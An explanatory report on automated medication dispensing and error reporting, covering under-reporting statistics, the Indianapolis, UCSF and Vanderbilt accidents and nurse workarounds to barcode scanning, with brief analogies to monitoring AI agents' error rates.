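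*Impact of a Hospital Information System-Integrated Automated Dispensing Cabinet on Medication Use* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers an emergency department in Incheon, South Korea. Any staff member there could report an error anonymously, even one they weren't involved in. Reports fell from 41 in the second half of 2019 to 14 in the first half of 2020. The hospital installed the cabinet in November 2019, so the "before" period includes the weeks of its installation.

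Most of the fall was in delivery errors, which went from 17 to 2. This is plausible because a drug already in the department doesn't need delivering. Reported errors fell from 13 to 2 for drugs stocked in the cabinet, but only from 11 to 10 for other drugs. A general loss of interest in reporting should have reduced both, so this comparison is the best evidence in the study that the cabinet prevented some errors.

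The study provides much less information about what patients received. Of the 55 reported errors, 50 never reached a patient. The pharmacy issued about 800 doses a day for the department, yet staff reported only six administration errors in the year.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of the four studies. It covers about 127 million medication orders at a 2,202-bed Taiwanese hospital between 2017 and 2023. The hospital introduced cabinets, then barcode scanning, then a picking counter that lights up and unlocks the correct drawer. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of orders to 0.0038% with the cabinets, 0.0035% with barcode scanning and 0.0014% with the picking counter. The decrease from cabinets to barcode scanning was not statistically significant.

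Chance cannot explain the overall fall, because the hospital had 3,703 reports. A gradual decline in reporting over seven years might explain part of it, but probably not all, because wrong-drug errors fell from 3.0 to 1.5 per 100,000 orders after the cabinets arrived, while wrong-patient errors stayed at about 0.3. A cabinet should help much more with picking the right drug than with identifying the patient.

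The rates themselves are harder to believe. Yu and colleagues cite a review that put dispensing errors at 1.6% across pharmacies worldwide, about 250 times the hospital's rate before it bought any of the machines. It is also unclear what the hospital counted as an error. Two pharmacists graded the 3,703 reported "errors" on a standard American scale and put 3,629 of them in category A, which means circumstances that could cause an error. Many of these were presumably picking mistakes that someone caught inside the pharmacy, which would belong in category B, for errors that did not reach the patient. Only four reported errors reached a patient in seven years.

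### Reported and observed rates

Observers find errors at a much higher rate than incident reports suggest. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities*, Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002) recorded errors in 605 of 3,216 doses (19%) at American hospitals and nursing facilities. A later review of observation studies by Keers, Williams and colleagues (2013), *Prevalence and nature of medication administration errors in health care settings*, also found errors in nearly one dose in five.

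To compare this with the intensive care units in southern Taiwan, the two rates need similar denominators. Tu and colleagues give an administration error rate of 0.09% before the cabinets, but this is the number of errors divided by the number of days patients spent in the units, not by doses. The pharmacy made about ten dispensations per patient per day. Dividing by those instead gives:

17 ÷ 206,728 ≈ 8 reported errors per 100,000 dispensations

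605 ÷ 3,216 ≈ 19,000 observed errors per 100,000 doses

The observed rate is more than 2,000 times higher than the reported rate. Some of this difference comes from the definition of an error. In the American study, 43% of the errors were doses given at the wrong time, and few nurses would report a late tablet. Without the timing errors, the observed rate is about 11%, still more than 1,000 times the reported rate.

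The studies also come from different countries and decades, and nobody observed the nurses in the Taiwanese units, so their true error rate is unknown and may have been well below 11%. But better care doesn't plausibly explain a thousandfold difference, especially since the Australian researchers found thousands of errors and no reports within the same hospitals. Tu and colleagues mention that their hospital used incentives and penalties to stop staff from withholding reports. Penalties may persuade nurses to report the errors they know about, but errors that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

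### How reports can rise while errors fall

Under-reporting would matter less if it were constant. If staff always reported 2% of errors, a 30% fall in errors would produce, on average, a 30% fall in reports. The difficulty is that the share can change:

number of reports = number of errors × share of errors reported

Suppose a ward makes 200 errors in the six months before it gets a cabinet and 140 in the six months after, a fall of 30%. Staff report 2% of their errors in the first period. In the second, training on the new cabinet makes them more alert to mistakes, and they report 4%.

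Before: 200 × 0.02 = 4 reports

After: 140 × 0.04 = 5.6, or about 6 reports

Reports have risen by about 40%, even though the ward has become safer. If staff instead go on making 200 errors but report 1% of them rather than 2%, reports fall from 4 to 2 and the cabinet appears to have halved the error rate. A researcher who has only the reports cannot tell whether the number of errors changed or the share reported did.

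The share can change by much more than this. Nurses in a Swiss heart surgery department reported 288 errors in one month when they tried a simple new form, many more than the usual system detected, according to *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department*. TechTarget says the US inspector general reported in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, and in 2025 that they missed 49%. If the two figures are comparable, the share captured rose from 14% to 51%. In England, acute hospitals sent the national system 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to the emphasis on patient safety and staff's willingness to report.

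Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their cabinet may have changed how staff reported errors. They argue that it probably encouraged reporting, in which case errors fell by even more than reports did. That is possible, but their second period included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff may have had less time to file reports. They rightly say that their results describe the number of errors reported, not the true number.

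Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. Of the two Sydney hospitals, the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit. Across English hospitals, Howell and colleagues found no significant link between reporting rates and mortality or patient satisfaction. Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting, and lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents.

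Even so, an American pharmacy accreditor treats a lower rate of reported dispensing errors as better performance. ISMP's *Why “Benchmarking” Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* objects that "the easiest way to improve your error rate is to stop reporting". ISMP wants hospitals to aim for more reports, particularly of errors that staff catch before they reach a patient.

### What reports are good for

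Incident reports are much better for showing what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. Suppose an error happens once in 100,000 doses. Researchers who observe 3,000 doses have about a 3% chance of seeing it. A reporting system that covers hundreds of hospitals will probably receive several accounts of it, even if staff report only a few percent of cases.

A single report can be enough to find a cause. AHRQ PSNet's *Right Place, Right Drug, Wrong Strength* describes a child who received almost five times the ordered dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and needed repeated doses of an antidote. The hospital's investigation found that a temporary pharmacist had stocked the cabinet with a stronger solution than usual, and that the nurse had not checked the concentration against the order.

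Wang and colleagues also used reports to help explain the errors at the Taipei hospital. Some compartments held two to four kinds of bottled medicine, so a nurse could easily take the wrong one. The cabinet's screen showed the daily amount, such as two bottles, above the instruction to take out one.

Pooling incident reports from several hospitals can reveal a flaw in the machine's design. KHN, an American health news service, reviewed reports supplied by ISMP and found at least seven cases since 2019 in which staff typed three or fewer letters into a cabinet and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. Hospitals do not have to report most mix-ups, so there were almost certainly more. The two biggest cabinet makers, Omnicell and BD, have agreed to update their machines to follow the advice to require five letters.

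*Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, a study of a voluntary reporting system, warns that staff may concentrate on reporting incidents they find extraordinary or especially important. This helps in discovering new kinds of failure, but it means that the mix of reports does not match the mix of errors.

A lack of harmful reports also doesn't mean that nobody was harmed. Tu and colleagues classified every reported error with cabinet drugs as harmless, and Yu and colleagues found no harm in seven years of reports. But observers at the Australian children's hospitals saw 144 harmful administration errors, none of which had been reported. The National Academies describe an earlier comparison of ways to find adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines). Of 617 such events, chart review found 65%, computer surveillance of records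 found 45% and voluntary reports found 4%.

### Incident counts from AI systems

The same arithmetic applies to incident reports about deployed AI systems. If an AI agent renews a prescription at the wrong dose, the error is counted only if a patient, pharmacist or doctor notices it, realises that the agent made it and tells someone who keeps a record. An absurd dose will probably be counted, but a wrong dose that looks plausible may not be.

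Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and its operator receives five reports of wrong renewals. After an update, it receives three. The new version may make fewer errors, its errors may be harder to spot, or users may have stopped checking because the agent is usually right. If the operator had added a "report a problem" button at the same time, reports might have gone up even if the update had made the agent safer.

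To find the error rate, the operator needs something closer to direct observation. Pharmacists could compare a random sample of 500 renewals with the patients' records. If they found 10 errors, the rate would be about 2%, or roughly 200 wrong renewals a month, and the five reports would represent about one error in 40. This should be easier than following a nurse around a ward, because software can log every action an agent takes for reviewers to examine later. Reviewers would still need to check the log against the patient's record, since a logged renewal may have the wrong dose.

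## Three accidents with automated dispensing

Investigators have traced in detail how mistakes got past several checks and reached patients in three American accidents: heparin overdoses in Indianapolis in 2006, an antibiotic overdose in San Francisco in 2013, and a fatal drug mix-up at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in 2017. Error rates don't show how this happens. In all three accidents, the machine that supplied the drug worked as designed.

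A single accident shows that a failure is possible and which checks did not stop it, but not how often the failure happens. Nor does it show whether the hospital would have had fewer accidents without the machine, because nobody investigates the doses on which the machine prevented a mistake. These cases became famous because infants died, a dose was absurd, or prosecutors charged a nurse, so they are not typical dispensing errors. Anyone who knows how an accident ended can also spot the missed warnings much more easily than the staff could at the time.

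### Indianapolis: one restocking mistake and six infants

Nurses on the newborn intensive care unit at Methodist Hospital used heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to keep infants' intravenous lines open. Their cabinet normally held vials of 10 units per millilitre. The hospital also stocked adult vials that were 1,000 times as concentrated, at 10,000 units per millilitre. According to *Preemie deaths prompt special heparin caution* (2006), a pharmacy technician with 25 years' experience loaded the adult vials into the cabinet by mistake. Five nurses then gave heparin from those vials to six infants, and three of the infants died.

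The pharmacy had the first chance to catch the mistake, but nobody checked the technician's work. *Vial Mistakes Involving Heparin* (Vanderveen, 2009) lists the lack of a second check or barcode scan among the causes. The technician's reading of the label was therefore the only safeguard before the vials reached the ward.

The cabinet could not detect the mistake either. Its software controlled who opened the drawer and for which patient, then locked it to prevent anyone from withdrawing the same dose twice. But no automated check stopped a nurse from taking the wrong medicine out of the open drawer, according to Fox News's *Indiana Infant Overdose Reveals Hospital Error*.

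The hospital also had a rule meant to prevent this kind of overdose. After two children there received too much heparin in 2001, the hospital found that it was keeping adult and children's strengths on the same floors. It then allowed only one strength in children's areas. The rule was sensible and may well have prevented mistakes for five years, but Sam Odle, the hospital's chief executive, said that the nurses relied on it and filled their syringes without reading the labels.

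The labels were correct. The adult vial was the same size as the infant one, but its label was dark blue instead of light blue and had the name "Heparin" instead of "Hep-Lock". Vanderveen cites an earlier study in which nurses choosing a drug relied most on finding it in its expected place, while anaesthetists relied most on the colour of the container. Here the wrong vials were in the expected place. Staff were slow to work out why the infants' condition had suddenly changed. All six infants had received the heparin by the time staff found the cause and gave a drug to reverse it.

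An upstream error reached many patients because their drugs came from the same cabinet. The five nurses who handled the vials were not independent checks, because they all relied on the same assumption about the cabinet. Vanderveen's article also describes a heparin mix-up without a cabinet, in which an anaesthetist took the wrong vial from an ordinary cart and twice gave a patient about a hundredth of the intended dose. After a blood test showed that the drug was not working, the anaesthetist found the vial in the rubbish and read the label. People confuse heparin vials with or without automation, but the mistake at the cart affected only one patient.

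Methodist Hospital responded mostly by adding checks. One person now had to take drugs from the pharmacy's stock, and another had to read the label and load the cabinet. Two nurses had to confirm each infant's dose. The hospital also removed all 10,000-unit vials and brought forward its plans for barcode scanning.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two people make their mistakes independently. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another NMBA Accident* (2018) cites a calculation by ISMP's Canadian counterpart for a task that people get wrong 5% of the time. If a second person also misses 5% of errors, and the two people's mistakes are unrelated, the share of errors that gets through is:

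0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

But according to the same article, researchers have found a reduction of only about 30%, which would bring 5% down to 3.5%. One likely reason is that the second person often shares the first person's assumptions, as the nurses in Indianapolis did. Removing the adult vials from the hospital was probably the stronger measure, because it did not depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

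A similar accident happened a year later, when nurses at Cedars-Sinai Hospital in Los Angeles gave concentrated heparin to the newborn twins of the actor Dennis Quaid. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Let's Stop the Bleeding* (2006) describes several other restocking errors. In one, staff found magnesium sulfate in the heparin drawers of two cabinets before any patient received it. In another, a technician had loaded vials that were ten times too strong, and a patient received 20,000 units instead of 2,000. The nurse noticed quickly, and the patient was not harmed.

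AI agents can repeat errors in the same way. If every copy of a prescription agent reads the same dosing table, a wrong entry for a drug affects every patient on that drug until somebody corrects the entry.

### San Francisco: a wrong order carried out exactly

In July 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, entered the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows Digitizing Health Care New Book* (2015) confirms that the hospital gave him 39 pills instead of one. Most other accounts put the ordered dose at 38½ pills.

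Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, investigated the case and described it in the book *The Digital Doctor*. Nearly every published account draws on Wachter's, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. Wachter worked at the hospital and interviewed the people involved, and the hospital has published the main facts, which makes the account more credible.

The doctor meant to order one 160 mg tablet. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* traces the mistake to the way the hospital had set up its software for children's orders. As readers discuss in *The Overdose* (2015), an online thread about Wachter's articles, the order screen used milligrams per kilogram of body weight where the doctor was thinking in milligrams. The software therefore multiplied the 160 by the patient's weight. The number of tablets implies a weight of about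 38.5 kg:

160 mg per kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg

6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

The software displayed alerts on this order, but the doctor and the pharmacist both proceeded despite them. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), clinicians often overrode alerts because there were so many, often about trivial matters, and the system did not distinguish a small discrepancy from a dangerous one.

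These alerts were soft stops, which warn the user but let the order continue, whereas hard stops block it (ISMP, *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*). UCSF could have made it impossible to select doses several times above the published maximum but decided against it, according to a passage by Wachter reproduced on the blog Slackfeed (2015). In a hospital that treats rare diseases, hard limits can block legitimate orders, because some patients need unusual doses. But a limit of, say, ten times the normal maximum would have blocked this order and almost no legitimate ones.

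The next check was a review by Benjamin Chan, the children's pharmacist on duty, who approved the order. Every medication order for the children's service needed his approval, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book.

The order then went to the pharmacy's robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot collected the tablets, sealed them in barcoded packages and bound them onto about half a dozen plastic rings. Nicholas Carr, a writer on automation, quotes Chan on the blog Rough Type as saying that the hospital had "eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot" because the robot was so expensive and so accurate. Technicians only sorted its output by ward. The robot was accurate here, since it packed exactly what the order specified, but a pharmacist at that point could have noticed that the order itself was strange. By removing the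 check for robot mistakes, the hospital seems to have also removed this chance to catch a strange order.

The last check was Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Levitt thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, but saw that the head nurse was busy. Levitt scanned the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research programme, and gave him all the pills.

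The robot had packed the tablets from the order, and the scan compared them with that same order, so they would have matched whatever dose the doctor had entered. If one order in 10,000 contains a wrong dose, and the scanner confirms every dose that matches its order, the chance that the order is wrong after a successful scan is still one in 10,000. The pile of 39 packages was much better evidence about the order, because hardly any correct order calls for 39 tablets at once.

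The machines carried out a wrong order faithfully, and the agreement between them was taken as proof that the order was right. The order, the packages and the scan were all copies of one number, so they were not the separate confirmations they appeared to be. Two AI agents that check each other's work against the same faulty record would agree for the same reason.

Just after midnight, the boy felt numbness and tingling all over, which worsened over the next two hours, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He then had a seizure but recovered.

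KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) suggests that 20 years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills would probably have questioned the order. That is very likely true of this order, but it doesn't mean the old system was safer overall. The same article cites Wachter's estimate that a paper order could take up to 50 steps to reach the patient, with bad handwriting and copying mistakes along the way.

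Carr goes further and argues that the sealed, barcoded package "pretty much guaranteed" that Levitt would dismiss her own doubts. This seems too strong. Levitt was fairly new, had nobody free to ask and had thought of a plausible explanation for the dose, and any of these could have mattered as much as the packaging. Researchers can't separate automation bias from ordinary reluctance to bother a busy colleague in a single case, so they need experiments to measure the bias.

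### Vanderbilt: an override that had become routine

Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from bleeding in the brain when Vanderbilt sent her for a whole-body scan on 26 December 2017. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam. She received vecuronium instead, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors use it on patients who are on a ventilator or about to go on one.

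ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reconstructs the error from a report by federal inspectors, and Patient Safety Solutions gives the times from the same inspection. The doctor entered the order at 2:47 p.m., a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and the cabinet released vecuronium at 2:59. The pharmacist's review therefore worked, and the correct drug had been available on the patient's profile for ten minutes when the nurse took the wrong one.

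The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was helping across the unit that day and training a new colleague. At the cabinet in the neurological intensive care unit, she opened Murphey's profile and typed "VE". Nothing came up, because the cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed a setting, and the profile listed the drug as midazolam. Vaught then used a cabinet override, which bypassed the safeguard of searching only the drugs on Murphey's profile. She typed "VE" again and selected the first result, the paralytic vecuronium.

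A red box on the screen warned that the drug should be associated with an order for immediate use. This warning was poorly suited to the situation because Vaught believed she had such an order. It also didn't mention that a patient given the drug had to be on a ventilator. The hospital classed drugs like vecuronium as high-alert but had no special precautions for taking them by override. ISMP notes that most cabinets can show a message specific to the drug, and some can require a second person to confirm a removal.

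The vial gave Vaught another chance to catch the mistake. Vecuronium is a powder that staff must mix with fluid, while Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught noticed the powder and turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions on the back, but did not read the name on the front. She later said she had assumed the hospital had bought a substitute because of a drug shortage. The cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", which she either missed or did not take in.

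A bedside barcode scan would very probably have stopped the error, because nobody had ordered vecuronium for Murphey. But the hospital had not yet extended scanning to radiology. According to *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a report by the Florida hospital system UF Health, Vaught looked for a scanner there and found none.

After giving the injection, Vaught left for another task in the emergency department. Accounts differ on who was supposed to watch Murphey. ISMP reports that a radiology technician had told Murphey's main nurse that Murphey would need monitoring. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the technician asked whether Murphey needed monitoring and the nurse said no. UF Health adds that a technician assured Vaught that somebody would be watching. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing, and they took her closed eyes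 as a sign that she was relaxed. After 25 to 30 minutes, a staff member who had come to move her found her unresponsive. A team restarted her heart, but she had suffered severe brain damage and died the next day after doctors withdrew life support.

The error arose through an override process that was meant for exceptions but had become routine. A nurse who rarely uses overrides has a reason to slow down when using one. At Vanderbilt, nurses had used overrides to get almost two dozen medicines for Murphey in the days before her death, according to ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022). Vaught told the state nursing board that overrides were part of everyday practice and were needed even to get a bag of fluids.

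KFF Health News's *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports why this may have happened. Vaught said that a 2017 upgrade to the hospital's records had caused long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. Ethan Gulley, another former Vanderbilt nurse, testified that all the nurses had delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the problem had ended weeks before Murphey's death, according to UF Health. Both accounts could be true, since nurses may well keep using overrides out of habit after a software problem ends. Either way, a delay at the cabinet does not explain this override, which followed a failed search.

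Other nurses have made nearly the same mistake. ISMP received reports, both before and after Murphey's death, of staff searching a cabinet for Versed by typing "VE" and taking vecuronium. In five years, Pennsylvania's reporting system received 154 reports of medication errors involving drugs of the same type as vecuronium, and 37% were wrong-drug errors. A nurse therefore doesn't have to be exceptionally careless to make this mistake. The five-letter search that ISMP now recommends would have separated the two names.

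Users of AI agents can develop the same habit with permission prompts, where a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests a day has little reason to read the next one closely.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

As soon as the treatment team had resuscitated Murphey, Vaught told them she had given Versed, as she still believed, and handed over the vial. Another nurse read the label and recognised the mistake. Vanderbilt fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. The case became public only after an anonymous tip in 2018 led to the federal inspection.

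In February 2019, prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The state's health department had at first closed her case without action, but it reopened the case, and the nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021. On 25 March 2022, a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to probation.

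The prosecution argued that the override was reckless and formed the basis of the homicide charge. It said Vaught had then ignored the warnings on the screen and the vial, failed to read the label and left the patient alone, all against her training. A nursing consultant who testified for the prosecution compared her conduct to drunk driving, and a prosecutor said she had been "driving with her eyes closed". The prosecution also denied that the lack of a scanner in radiology was a failure of the hospital's system, arguing that nurses could still rely on the "five rights" they are trained to check: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

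The prosecution's argument that Vaught should have read the vial is hard to rebut, because reading the front takes a few seconds and no technology. The everyday use of overrides explains why she used one to open the cabinet, but not why she prepared and injected a drug without reading its name. The prosecution's claim that nothing would have stopped her from giving vecuronium is much weaker, because a scanner probably would have.

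ISMP argued that the trial put the blame for a whole system's failure on one nurse. It pointed to the two-letter search, the separate searches for brand and generic names, the paralytic stored loose in the cabinet instead of in a sealed emergency kit, an order under a brand name that had been off the market since 2003, and the lack of scanning in radiology. In its view, the five rights are goals, and a hospital can hold nurses responsible only for following the procedures it designs to achieve them. In 2016, a year before Murphey died, ISMP had published advice on storing paralytics safely. The defence called only one witness, and ISMP complained that the jury never heard a proper explanation of the system's failures.

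Its main legal argument concerned recklessness, which requires someone to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Vaught knew she was using an override and departing from procedure, but ISMP argued that this doesn't prove she knew she might kill someone, particularly as nurses around her used overrides every day. The jury seems to have agreed on that point, because it acquitted her of reckless homicide. Criminal negligence, unlike recklessness, doesn't require awareness of the risk.

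The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether a fatal mistake of this kind should be a crime. UF Health notes that Florida has no offence like Tennessee's criminally negligent homicide, and requires a much more extreme degree of negligence. The neglect conviction conflicts more directly with ISMP's account. UF Health describes the neglect law as applying to people who neglect a patient "knowingly", but ISMP maintains that Vaught saw no serious risk in leaving a stable patient after what she thought was 1 mg of a sedative.

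An agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the state health department also believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", KFF Health News reports. But the agent had investigated only Vaught's actions, and the department did not penalise the hospital. Federal officials briefly threatened its Medicare funding, then accepted a plan of correction.

The Indianapolis case makes it hard to explain the prosecution by the nurse's conduct alone. Five nurses there also gave a dangerous drug without reading the label, and three infants died. Their conduct was arguably more understandable, because they had not used an override and had a hospital rule to rely on, but the central omission was the same. Methodist Hospital announced the deaths within a day, accepted the blame for having too few safeguards, and did not discipline the nurses or the technician.

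Individual care still matters when the system is to blame. The nurse who read the label on Murphey's vial identified the error at once, and reading it earlier could have saved Murphey. But punishing Vaught didn't change the search function or put a scanner in radiology, and the next nurse to type "VE" would have seen the same list. Vanderbilt and other hospitals have since made such changes, including scanning in radiology and sealed kits for paralytic drugs.

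ISMP also warned that the verdict would discourage staff from reporting errors, since prosecutors had used Vaught's own admissions against her. The warning is plausible, because fear of punishment already keeps some staff from reporting, but ISMP gave no measurements to support it.

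## Workarounds found by watching and interviewing nurses

Nurses at Vanderbilt were using overrides every day before one override led to a death. Researchers who watched and interviewed nurses elsewhere found that departures from procedure are common. At four Dutch hospitals, nurses departed from the scanning procedure for nearly two thirds of doses. Most of this research is about bedside barcode scanning, because cabinet overrides are easier to study from the cabinets' own records. It provides good evidence of what nurses do and why, but much less of what happens to patients as a result.

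A workaround is a response to an obstacle, so whether an act counts as one depends on the reason for it. In *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) counted skipping a patient's wristband check as a workaround when nurses skipped it because of the time it took. By that definition, a nurse who forgets the check has made a mistake rather than used a workaround. Later studies did not always distinguish the two.

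### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

*Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (Patterson and colleagues, 2002) compared medication rounds before and after barcode scanning was introduced. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) compiled the list of workarounds that later researchers built on. It covered five American hospitals, studied between 2003 and 2006. One was a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest, and the other four belonged to an East Coast group with 929 beds in total.

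They combined five methods. They made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers, and sat in on hospital meetings about scanning. At the Midwestern hospital they joined an exercise in which staff listed every way the medication process could fail, and 92 of the 202 failures involved scanning. Finally, they analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals. The logs covered some 300,000 doses and included the reason the nurse gave for each override. An observer can also see workarounds that look like normal scans in the logs, such as a nurse scanning a barcode taped to a doorframe.

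Seven of the 15 workarounds omit a step. A nurse may scan a drug without reading its label, give it without scanning it, or fail to scan the patient. Nurses also gave drugs without verifying a changed order or reading the conditions attached to a dose, and skipped double checks. The seventh involves doctors, who may not check the record of doses given and so fail to stop drugs the patient no longer needs.

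One workaround puts the steps in the wrong order: the nurse records a dose as given before the patient has taken it.

The other seven workarounds change a step or add one that the hospital does not allow. Nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes, carried several patients' drugs at once, scanned labels they had removed from the drugs, or scanned one package several times instead of each package once. Some took the scanner into the room and left the cart, with its warning screen, in the corridor. Others recorded a full dose after giving part of one, or muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients, much as some users of AI agents switch off permission prompts.

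Of the 31 causes, 12 were organisational, such as understaffing or a pharmacy that sends the wrong size of tablet. Eleven were technological, three came from the task, three from the surroundings and two from the patient. Hospitals had created some of these obstacles themselves. Stickers reminding staff to scan the barcodes covered some of them, making them unreadable. After a few batteries failed, staff kept the machines charging continually. This wore the batteries out faster, and one hospital group eventually had to replace them all.

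Koppel and colleagues linked most of the 31 causes to more than one workaround. They linked 19 to giving a drug without scanning it, so a hospital that bought better scanners would leave many of those causes in place.

### Four workarounds taken apart

Wristbands can be hard to scan because they are soaked, torn or chewed, because the patient is asleep, or because the computer cart does not fit into the room. Nurses therefore kept extra copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts, clipboards or their own belts, and some wore several on a sleeve. Scanning a copy opens the patient's record, and the software can still compare the drug with the order in it, but it can no longer check that the person in the bed is that patient. If the nurse gives the drug to the wrong person, the record still shows a correctly identified patient.

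A double check needs a second nurse, and a busy ward may not have one to spare. The quickest workaround is for the second nurse to confirm on the screen without looking at the drug. Nobody then reads the label a second time, but the record shows that two people checked every dose. This may be worse than having no double check, because the first nurse may take less care when expecting a second check.

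Some doses come in several packages. Suppose a doctor orders 200 mg and the nurse has what appear to be four 50 mg tablets, each packed separately. Scanning one package four times is faster than scanning all four, and the software accepts it, but it leaves the other three unchecked. If one of them contains a 100 mg tablet, the patient receives 250 mg while the record shows 200 mg.

The fourth workaround is to record the dose before the patient takes it. The software prompts the nurse to record the dose straight after the scan, when the nurse may still have to crush a tablet or assemble an infusion, and the patient may be slow to swallow. Some systems also time out if the nurse takes too long. A nurse who records the dose early loses the chance to record what the patient actually took. If the patient then refuses the drug, the record still shows it as given, and a doctor who relies on that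 record may conclude that the drug is not working.

### What the override logs add

None of these four workarounds needs a scan override, so the override logs miss them. In December 2005 the logs of the four East Coast hospitals covered 307,698 drug administrations, and nurses used a scan override, with a reason that the researchers could classify, for 31,772 of them:

31,772 ÷ 307,698 = 10.3%

For patient scans, the figure was 6,035 of 142,203, or 4.2%. The printed subtotals don't quite add up, but one is probably a misprint, and the rate fits the others.

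Nurses recorded only that the barcode would not scan in 24,620 of the drug overrides, about three quarters. Another 5,062 involved a missing or damaged barcode. For patient overrides, the most common reason was a missing or unreadable wristband (3,631), followed by equipment failure (1,334). Nurses hardly ever cited the procedure being slow, and they said scanning was unnecessary in only three drug overrides.

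Nurses chose these reasons for a log their managers could read. A nurse who skipped the scan to save time would probably rather select "won't scan" than admit it, so the logs are likely to undercount scans skipped for that reason. Some overrides are also not workarounds, because some drugs have no barcode to scan. The rate of workarounds could therefore be higher or lower than the 10.3%.

The same hospitals also had evidence that scanning helped. Over a year, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, for example by finding the right drug or patient. That is nearly four for every 1,000 times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient. If the 31,772 doses without a confirming scan contained mismatches at the same rate, there would have been about 120 mismatches that month. This estimate is rough because nurses may have caught some by reading the label, and drugs that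 won't scan may be unusual in other ways.

### The Dutch study of workarounds and errors

Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could allow but did not count how many occurred. Van der Veen (2018) notes in the doctoral thesis *Information technology and medication safety* that several researchers assumed workarounds led to safety incidents, although the effect was unknown. A Dutch team set out to measure that effect at four of the eight hospitals in the Netherlands that used barcode scanning when the team planned the study.

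The protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), describes the method. Three pharmacy students, who had to pass an exam in observation, accompanied nurses on their rounds. They used disguised observation, presenting themselves as monitors of the ward's medication distribution system. After each round they compared their notes with the doctors' orders to find errors, and with the ward's written procedures to find workarounds.

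*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%. The team had planned for workarounds in 8%. In 36% of the cases with workarounds, the problem was procedural, typically that the nurse scanned nothing. In 28% it concerned the patient scan, usually because the patient had no wristband on, and in 11% it concerned the drug scan.

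Errors were more common when nurses used workarounds. van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, report an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This does not mean three times as many errors. If 10% of doses without a workaround contained an error, the odds ratio would imply about 25% of doses with one:

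0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111

0.111 × 3.06 = 0.34

0.34 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 25%

The number of patients per nurse predicted workarounds best. Nurses used workarounds in 85% of administrations when they had six or more patients, and in 45% when they had five or fewer (adjusted odds ratio 5.61, confidence interval 2.90 to 10.83). They used them in 94% of administrations on evening rounds and 54% on early morning rounds (adjusted odds ratio 3.60, confidence interval 2.11 to 6.14). Workarounds were also somewhat more common with drugs that patients don't swallow, such as injections and inhalers, and with rarely used drugs.

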